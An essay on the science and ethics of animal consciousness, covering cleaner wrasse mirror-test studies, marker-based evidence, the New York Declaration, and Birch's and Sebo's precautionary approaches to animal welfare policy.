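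In 2019 Masanori Kohda and colleagues reported in *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications* that the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, had passed the mirror test. Cleaner wrasses eat parasites off larger fish, so they are good at spotting odd marks on skin and have reason to care about them. They have no hands, so Kohda's team put a brown mark under the skin of their throats and watched whether they scraped the spot on the bottom of the tank after seeing themselves in a mirror. The researchers argued that a hard-wired response to parasites couldn't explain a pass, because a cleaner wrasse that sees a parasite bites it. A fish that took its reflection for another fish, they reasoned, should have bitten the mirror.

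Critics wanted more fish and asked whether the fish had felt the mark instead of recognising it. They also thought scraping was a poor substitute for touching, since fish scrape themselves anyway. The fish had swum upside down and made other odd movements in front of the mirror, up to 400 times a day, and the researchers took these as attempts to find out how the reflection worked. In *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, de Waal thought this speculative and wrote that it took "generous interpretations" to call the fish's behaviour self-inspection.

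Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022) answered the critics with more experiments in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*. They report that all 14 new fish scraped their throats when they had a brown mark and a mirror, and that none did so without the mirror. Seeing another fish with the same mark didn't make them scrape. Marks placed deeper under the skin did make them scrape without a mirror, so the critics were right to worry about touch, but the shallower marks were probably not irritating the fish.

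Blue and green marks had no effect. The researchers concluded that a mark has to matter to the animal, as one that resembles a parasite does. A sceptic could say that the fish have a special response to brown spots, and the results fit both explanations. This repeats the argument about unnatural tasks, though here the researchers had chosen the species from the start for its interest in parasites.

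Kohda, Bshary and colleagues (2023), in *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, then tested the fish with photographs. Fish that had never seen a mirror often attacked pictures of themselves and of strangers. After passing the mirror test, they attacked pictures of their own face less, even when it was combined with a stranger's body, but they still attacked strangers' faces, even on their own body. Photographs don't move, so the fish weren't matching the image's movements to their own. But they had spent days opposite that face in the mirror, and might have come to treat it as a familiar neighbour. The team's tests with marked photographs are stronger evidence of self-recognition, because a mark on a neighbour gives a fish no reason to scrape its own throat.

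Most recently, *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish* (2025) presents fast recognition as evidence against associative learning, on the grounds that such learning can't happen quickly. This is a mistake. As Wynne said of the crow Betty, most models of learning allow any speed, so quick success can't rule them all out.

### Whether an ape would have passed

De Waal's doubts are interesting because he did more than anyone to promote the similarity default, though that default was always strongest for close relatives of humans, and fish are very distant ones. He proposed that self-awareness comes in degrees instead of being simply present or absent, so a species might understand something about mirrors without having the sense of self that apes have. He wanted researchers to stop using the mark test as the only test of self-awareness.

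Scientists would probably have accepted the wrasse results sooner if they had come from an ape, for two distinct reasons. One is that the tests weren't the same. When a chimpanzee looks into a mirror and puts a finger on its brow, there are few explanations other than self-recognition, whereas a fish that swims off and scrapes its throat may just have an itch. If the evidence from the fish is weaker, it is fair to ask for more of it.

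The other reason is that people already thought apes were more likely to recognise themselves. This can also be legitimate. Suppose a set of results is ten times as likely if the animal recognises itself as if it doesn't. A scientist who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a chimpanzee recognises itself should raise that to 91%. If she starts at 5% for a fish, she should raise that to 34%. She would then believe that the chimpanzee recognises itself but not that the fish does, even though she gave the evidence the same weight in both cases.

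But the tenfold figure depends on the controls, so the starting odds shouldn't affect it. By 2022 the wrasse experiments had several controls that Gallup's original procedure lacked, including marked companions. A critic who keeps asking for new controls because the animal is a fish, without offering another explanation for the results, is counting the low starting odds twice.

Some people conclude from the fish's pass that the mark test doesn't measure self-awareness. They may be right, but then a chimpanzee's pass doesn't show self-awareness either. De Waal's gradualism avoids holding fish to a stricter standard than apes, provided that he also asks how much an ape's pass shows.

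### What would change their minds

Researchers on both sides of the mindreading dispute have changed their minds. Povinelli became a sceptic after his early positive result did not hold up. Call and Tomasello doubted that apes understand false beliefs, but later helped produce evidence that they do.

Lurz said he needed a case where seeing and line of gaze differ. Mirrors provide one, because a person facing away from a chimpanzee can still see it in a mirror. In 2018 he and his colleagues reported that chimpanzees gesture to people in mirrors, and Kano and colleagues cite this as evidence against the line-of-gaze explanation. Heyes's test has had mixed results, and a sceptic who accepted it in advance should now think mindreading somewhat more likely. It is harder to say what would persuade Povinelli, since he thinks existing methods can't succeed. Nothing could persuade someone who is always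 willing to add another clause to the rule.

Defenders of mindreading also need to say which results would count against them. Kano and colleagues would like to test whether apes can follow a false belief about what an object is, and not only where it is. If the apes failed, that would suggest they track something simpler than beliefs. Kohda's team could have lost its case for self-recognition in wrasse if the fish had scraped themselves after seeing a marked companion. De Waal could say what an animal without hands would have to do in front of a mirror to show self-recognition without a generous interpretation.

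Royka and Santos's test of surprise is the most likely to change minds on both sides, because both accepted it before anyone knew the result. If bonobos don't look longer when an ignorant person immediately finds the food among 50 places than when a knowledgeable person does, the prediction that Townrow and Krupenye endorsed will have failed. Researchers should first check that the bonobos can show surprise at some other unlikely event. Otherwise, a failure could again mean only that the task was a bad one.

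## Whether to assume that all animals are conscious

Royka and Santos could name a situation in which a bonobo that understands ignorance should react differently from one that doesn't. Nobody has found a comparable test for consciousness, which is the capacity for subjective experience, such as what it feels like to see red or have toothache. Animals can't describe experiences as people can, and complicated behaviour is not enough to show that they have any.

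The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2025), in *Why is animal consciousness controversial?*, illustrates this with blindsight. People with this condition have damage to the primary visual cortex and report seeing nothing in part or all of their visual field, yet they can respond to objects there. One patient who reported being completely blind walked down a long corridor and avoided the obstacles.

An agreed theory of consciousness would help, but none exists. Tim Bayne writes in The Transmitter's *Babies, bees and bots* that he and Anil Seth listed 22 neurobiological theories in 2022, and that these disagree about which creatures are conscious. In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that scientists would find the neural basis of conscious experience within 25 years. Koch lost, and handed over the wine in 2023.

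Mistakes about consciousness also matter more than mistakes in most other disputes about animal minds. Few people would treat a jay differently if they learned that it could read minds. But *Animal sentience and the precautionary principle* (Birch, 2017) cites figures of between one and three trillion wild fish caught each year. If fish feel pain, enormous numbers of them may suffer because people assumed they didn't.

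### Looking for markers

Researchers who don't want to wait for a theory of consciousness use the marker method. They find out which traits go with conscious processing in humans and look for those traits in animals. The more of these markers an animal has, the more confident they become that it is conscious.

Bayne describes how researchers identify a marker of consciousness. If people hear the same tone several times and then a different one, their brains show a surprise response about 300 milliseconds later, even when they are unconscious. Researchers then play the whole pattern, AAAB, several times and follow it with AAAA. The last tone is the same as those just before it, but the pattern has changed, and the brain seems to respond to this change only in conscious people. Researchers have found the same response in newborn babies. Bayne has used this as evidence that babies are conscious,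 but he concedes that a marker of consciousness in adults may not be one in infants.

Researchers often look for animal behaviour that a reflex couldn't produce. In *Can a marker approach exclude?*, Branding describes experiments in which hermit crabs received electric shocks inside their shells. The crabs were slower to leave a good shell than a poor one. They seem to have weighed the shock against the value of the shell, and many researchers count such trade-offs as a marker of pain.

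Simple learning is less convincing evidence of consciousness. Birch (2020), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, points out that a rat's spinal cord can learn to avoid a harmful stimulus after researchers have disconnected it from the brain. He proposes looking for a group of abilities that conscious perception makes easier in humans, such as linking information from different senses. Using a technique called masking, researchers can show people an image that they process without consciously seeing it. If masking made bees lose all these abilities together, that would be better evidence than any one ability.

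### The worm that has the markers

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a nematode worm about a millimetre long, with 302 neurons. Kristin Andrews's *What is it like to be a crab?* cites a 2020 survey in which 24% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that worms are conscious, compared with 65% for fish and 89% for cats. Yet *C. elegans* can taste, smell and sense temperature. It stops reacting to repeated taps, and it learns to avoid salt after encountering it together with garlic.

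Andrews built an argument on this worm in 2024, which she summarises in *New paper in Mind & Language*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers rely on markers to decide which animals are conscious.
2. They can find markers in *C. elegans*, so by their own method they should become more confident that it is conscious.
3. They must therefore accept that the worm is conscious, reject the markers it has, or stop using markers to decide which animals are conscious.
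4. Andrews takes the third course, because she thinks that only a secure theory of consciousness can answer that question.
5. Research will lead to such a theory if scientists accept the hypothesis that all animals are conscious and ask how they are conscious instead of which ones are.

According to Branding, Andrews objects that rejecting the worm's markers because it has only 302 neurons assumes we know what consciousness requires, when scientists don't yet know even what is sufficient for it. She also doesn't think a positive result means much. In a conference abstract, *All Animals are Conscious*, Andrews (2022) argued that the marker method "all but guarantees a positive answer" for any animal researchers choose, including sponges, which have no neurons.

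The third step leaves out the possibility of becoming more confident that the worm is conscious, say from 1% to 5%, without accepting that it is. *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* likewise holds that markers can make consciousness more plausible in a group of animals without removing the uncertainty.

Andrews still has a good reason for doubt, because nobody knows how much a given trait should raise the probability that an animal is conscious. To know that, we would need to know how often the trait occurs in animals that aren't conscious. Researchers can compare how people respond to stimuli they report seeing with how they respond to stimuli they don't. They have no such comparison for worms, so they can't say whether a worm's learning should raise the probability from 1% to 5% or to 1.01%.

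### Could anything count against the assumption?

Birch called it "extreme" to assume that an animal is sentient unless there is conclusive evidence that it isn't. By "sentient" he means capable of experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. He was discussing animal protection law, several years before Andrews's paper, but one of his objections also applies to her proposal. He couldn't see how research would ever "prove otherwise" in an interesting case. In *Refining the precautionary framework* (2017), his reply to commentators, he added that there are no clear standards for evidence that sentience is absent.

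On one view, which Branding attributes to Andrews among others, the absence of markers of consciousness in an animal is no evidence that it isn't conscious. Branding compares markers to a metal detector that picks up gold but misses titanium. If people choose markers by starting from humans, the markers may pick up only human-like consciousness.

This is a good reason to give missing markers little weight but, as with failures on Povinelli's tests, not to ignore them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of conscious species and 10% of other species make a certain trade-off. Starting from even odds, finding the trade-off raises the probability of consciousness to 86%, and a good test that doesn't find it lowers the probability to 31%. If the figures are instead 6% and 1%, finding the trade-off still raises the probability to 86%, but not finding it lowers it only to 49%. If most conscious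 animals are very unlike us, the second case may be closer to the truth.

Researchers who think they know what consciousness is for can give more weight to the absence of behavior it would support. Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt concluded that roundworms aren't conscious, partly because they found no sign that the worms make trade-offs or give themselves painkillers. Branding warns that such arguments could fail because consciousness might do different things in different animals, as keratin does. Keratin forms scales and claws in reptiles, but a biologist who studied only reptiles would miss its use in fur and hooves.

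Andrews answers the charge of untestability by saying that her premise is open to revision. In *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, a post about a public declaration she helped to write, she accepts that further study might show that some species aren't conscious, but says that scientists can't conclude this until they ask the question. She also has a precedent in the work of Francis Crick and Koch, who in 1990 assumed, without first proving it, that the "higher mammals" have some essential features of consciousness, and chose vision as the easiest thing to study. Their assumption helped to start a productive field. Andrews thinks that scientists should now study simpler animals, just as someone who wants to know how machines add should start with an abacus rather than an electronic calculator.

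Assuming that all animals are conscious is a reasonable way to choose what to study, but it becomes a problem if researchers use the premise to judge theories. Suppose a theory implies that consciousness requires neurons. Sponges are animals without neurons, so anyone who holds that all animals are conscious must reject the theory before doing an experiment. To avoid this, researchers would have to let a successful theory overturn the premise, which Andrews's reply allows. But then the premise can't be evidence about sponges, and a scientist could study them just as well while thinking they probably feel nothing.

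The research also might not produce the theory she wants. *Against the search for a general theory of consciousness* argues that such a theory is unattainable. Branding discusses a related worry of Eric Schwitzgebel's. Even if we learned which features of the brain produce consciousness in humans, a snail would have only similar features, and the snail can't tell us whether they are similar enough. If we assume that the snail is conscious, we still have no way to check whether we are right.

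### The New York Declaration

Andrews, Birch and the philosopher Jeff Sebo met with 39 scholars to draft the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, and unveiled it at New York University on 19 April 2024, as York University reported. The signatories hold that there is "strong scientific support" for conscious experience in other mammals and in birds, and "at least a realistic possibility" of it in all other vertebrates and in many invertebrates, including octopuses and their relatives, crabs and their relatives, and insects. They also hold that when such a possibility exists, it is irresponsible to ignore it in decisions that affect the animal.

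The supporting page, *Background*, lists ten findings behind these claims. For one of them, Andreas Nieder and his colleagues trained crows to report with head gestures whether they had seen a light. The crows were usually right, but made mistakes when the light was very dim.

The signatories don't claim that insects are conscious or propose assuming that all animals are. They don't specify how probable a "realistic possibility" is. They ask people to consider risks to animals' welfare but don't specify what anyone should do. In *Rethinking Animal Consciousness Research to Prioritize Well-Being*, Baker, King and Lynn criticise the signatories for not denouncing captivity and invasive experiments, which researchers may use to look for markers of consciousness.

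By January 2025 the Declaration had 536 signatories. Andrews says the organisers chose a declaration over a review article to show broad agreement. But they invited signatures only from people who agreed, so the total doesn't show what share of experts agree. In *Premature declarations on animal consciousness hinder progress*, published in The Transmitter, the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau objected that overstating the evidence could hold back the search for better methods. His objection has more force against the claim about mammals and birds than against the claim about insects, because the Declaration calls consciousness in insects only a realistic possibility, which doesn't require much evidence.

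### What a reasonable sceptic can hold

Birch helped to organise the Declaration but describes himself as a reasonable sceptic. In his 2025 article he sets out his doubts as a conversation between three invented characters, one of whom is a sceptic with two strict rules. Under the first, which the astronomer John Herschel proposed, scientists may explain something only by a cause they have independent reason to think exists and could produce the effect. Darwin, for example, used selective breeding to show that selection is real and powerful before using it to explain the origin of species. The second rule excludes first-person evidence, meaning what people learn by attending to their own experience. Someone who accepts both rules can't explain a dog's excitement by a feeling, because nobody has shown without first-person evidence that feelings exist and affect behaviour.

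The moderate character replies that he went back to a museum because he had enjoyed his last visit, and that it would be perverse to ignore this evidence that enjoyment influences what people do. He also argues that we explain a child's laughter by a feeling, so we need a reason to explain a dog's excitement differently. These are good replies, although blindsight shows that the same action can occur with or without experience. The second rule also seems too strict, since it excludes the evidence that gave people the idea of consciousness.

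Even if the sceptic is right about both rules, he hasn't shown that dogs lack feelings. His rules apply equally to humans, and in everyday life he can still believe that his own dog is conscious. He also accepts that people who set animal welfare policy may err on the side of caution. He is therefore refusing to draw scientific conclusions about consciousness, which doesn't support assuming by default that animals lack it.

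### Four hypotheses for four purposes

Sebo argues in *Everything and nothing is conscious* that people need different assumptions for different purposes. He describes the best-supported hypothesis, the one most useful for research, and two for ethics.

| Purpose | Sebo's term | What the hypothesis should do | Which way he expects it to lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific theory | Actual hypothesis | Reflect the evidence and arguments | Towards including fewer beings |
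| Scientific practice | Working hypothesis | Help research to progress | Often towards including more |
| Ethical theory | Ideal hypothesis | Balance the risks of both kinds of error | Towards including more |
| Ethical practice | Non-ideal hypothesis | Lead to improvements that people will actually accept | Often towards including fewer |

One person could hold all four positions about ants. She might think there is a 10% chance that ants are conscious, but design an experiment as if they were. In her ethics, she might suppose, as in one of Sebo's examples, that ants can suffer a tenth as much as humans if they are conscious. Multiplying the two, she would treat the worst ant pain as about 1% as bad as the worst human pain. She might still campaign only for a law on crabs, because no parliament would pass one on ants.

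Sebo extends the question to plants and AI systems. For most of the beings he discusses, he prefers assigning a middling probability of consciousness to assuming that they are or are not conscious. He agrees with Andrews that assuming consciousness often helps research. But he thinks that other considerations, such as how easily scientists can test a hypothesis, may favour assuming that sponges are not conscious.

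The scheme makes it easier to see that Andrews is proposing a working hypothesis, but it is harder to apply in ethical practice. Sebo suggests that people might do best with a simple scale, such as 90% for mammals, 80% for birds and 70% for other vertebrates. He says that such figures would be practical approximations, but an official who received only the numbers couldn't tell how much they reflected evidence and how much they reflected convenience.

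### Letting the cost of mistakes set the standard

Birch offers a more exact way to take the consequences of error into account. Birch (2017), in *Animal Cognition and Human Values*, considers scientists who advise on animal welfare policy and must decide whether to affirm that a species has some mental state. He proposes that they affirm it when doing so gives the best expected result for the animals the policy affects. In simplified form, they should affirm it if:

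probability that the species has the state ÷ probability that it lacks it > welfare lost by wrongly affirming it ÷ welfare lost by wrongly not affirming it

He leaves out the effects on humans, because policymakers and industry already represent human interests, and the advisers would otherwise count them twice.

The rule doesn't always favour the animal-friendly hypothesis. Kristin Hagen and Donald Broom taught cows to press a button that opened a gate to food. The cows' heart rates rose as they learned the task, which might mean that they enjoyed learning. But the cows may have been frustrated, and farmers who install puzzles that cows don't enjoy may cause stress or neglect simpler improvements. The table applies Birch's rule to this case and to pain in crabs, with invented figures for the welfare at stake.

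| | Crabs feel pain | Cows enjoy puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare lost by wrongly affirming it | 1 | 20 |
| Welfare lost by wrongly not affirming it | 50 | 10 |
| Odds needed | 1 to 50 | 2 to 1 |
| Probability needed | About 2% | About 67% |
| Advice if the probability is 30% | Affirm | Don't affirm |

The same probability leads to opposite advice. Birch therefore rejects Morgan's Canon as a guide to policy, along with the reverse rule of crediting animals with mental states when in doubt. But scientists have to put numbers on welfare, which is difficult. Birch admits that they often don't understand how an animal's mental abilities affect its welfare, and that pain is an unusually easy case.

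### How much evidence of sentience is enough?

For animal protection law, Birch proposed a fixed threshold that doesn't require these calculations. He argued that lawmakers should protect a whole order of animals, such as the decapods (crabs, lobsters and their relatives), once scientists have statistically significant evidence of one credible indicator of sentience in one of its species. Such indicators include trade-offs and learning to take painkillers. He chose the order because nobody can test all of the roughly 15,000 species of decapod.

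Woodruff (2017), in *Scientific uncertainty and the animal sentience precautionary principle*, thinks the threshold is too low and wants evidence from several independent indicators. In one experiment, shore crabs avoided a shelter where they had received shocks, but the same researchers did not find this kind of learning with a slightly different design. Morphine seemed to relieve pain in two species of crab but not in a third. Woodruff fears that opponents of regulation will exploit such conflicting results, as he says they did for decades to delay a ban on leaded petrol in the United States.

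Statistics give him some support. If researchers ran 20 independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, on an order of animals that felt nothing, they would have a 64% chance of getting at least one significant result. Birch answers that he would list only indicators with a strong theoretical link to sentience, and that waiting for a second one could leave animals unprotected for decades. But he revised his proposal so that a single indicator might first lead to urgent research, with a presumption in favour of protection if nothing new emerges.

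Brown (2017), in *Not statistically significant, but still scientific*, raises an opposing objection. Researchers often have only a few animals to study, or animals that have lived closely with people, so a species may have no significant result but many weak ones in the same direction. Suppose that each of three independent findings is twice as likely if the species is sentient. Together they are eight times as likely, which raises a probability of 10% to 47%, far more than the crab example required.

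Birch rejects her suggestion because of how people argue about policy. In 2005 a European panel advised that the evidence "clearly indicates" that decapods can feel pain, which Birch thinks overstated what scientists knew then. In 2009 British bioscience organisations replied that "extensive studies" had found no such evidence, although nobody had carried out any. The European Union left decapods out of its 2010 directive on animal experiments. Birch wants a standard that both sides can check, and he thinks they would argue endlessly about how much weak evidence is enough.

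This is a sensible reason for a public rule, but the fixed threshold can exclude a species that his own welfare calculation would protect. He reduced this problem by accepting a proposal from another commentary, *A risk assessment and phylogenetic approach*, to use evolutionary relationships. If two orders of fish show indicators of sentience, and their common ancestor was probably sentient too, lawmakers can protect other orders descended from that ancestor.

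### Acting as if an animal is conscious

Someone can follow one of these rules without believing that the animal is conscious, just as the zookeeper can buy toys for an ape that may not be bored. Birch stresses that his advisers affirm that an animal has a mental state only for the purpose of a particular policy.

Sebo thinks it would be a mistake to make no concessions to ethics or practice, partly because a simple statement such as "all animals have a realistic chance of being conscious" can bring the public closer to the truth. Birch's moderate character similarly argues that scientists should consider how bad it is to miss important truths about animals, as well as how bad it is to believe falsehoods. These are good reasons to study animal consciousness and to talk publicly about the risk, but neither is evidence that a particular animal is conscious.

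Advisers can also do harm by claiming that an animal is conscious when the evidence only justifies caution. The European panel wanted to protect decapods and overstated the evidence, which, as Birch says, allowed others to question its reliability. The panel could have said that pain was plausible enough to justify protection.

An inflated estimate of the chance that an animal is conscious can also mislead people in later decisions. Suppose a charity can spare either 100 hens or 300 crabs from equal suffering, if they can suffer at all. It puts the chance that they can suffer at 90% for hens and 5% for crabs, so it should expect to spare 90 hens or 15 crabs, and should help the hens. If it had raised its figure for crabs to 50% as a precaution in an earlier decision, it would expect to spare 150 and would help the crabs instead.
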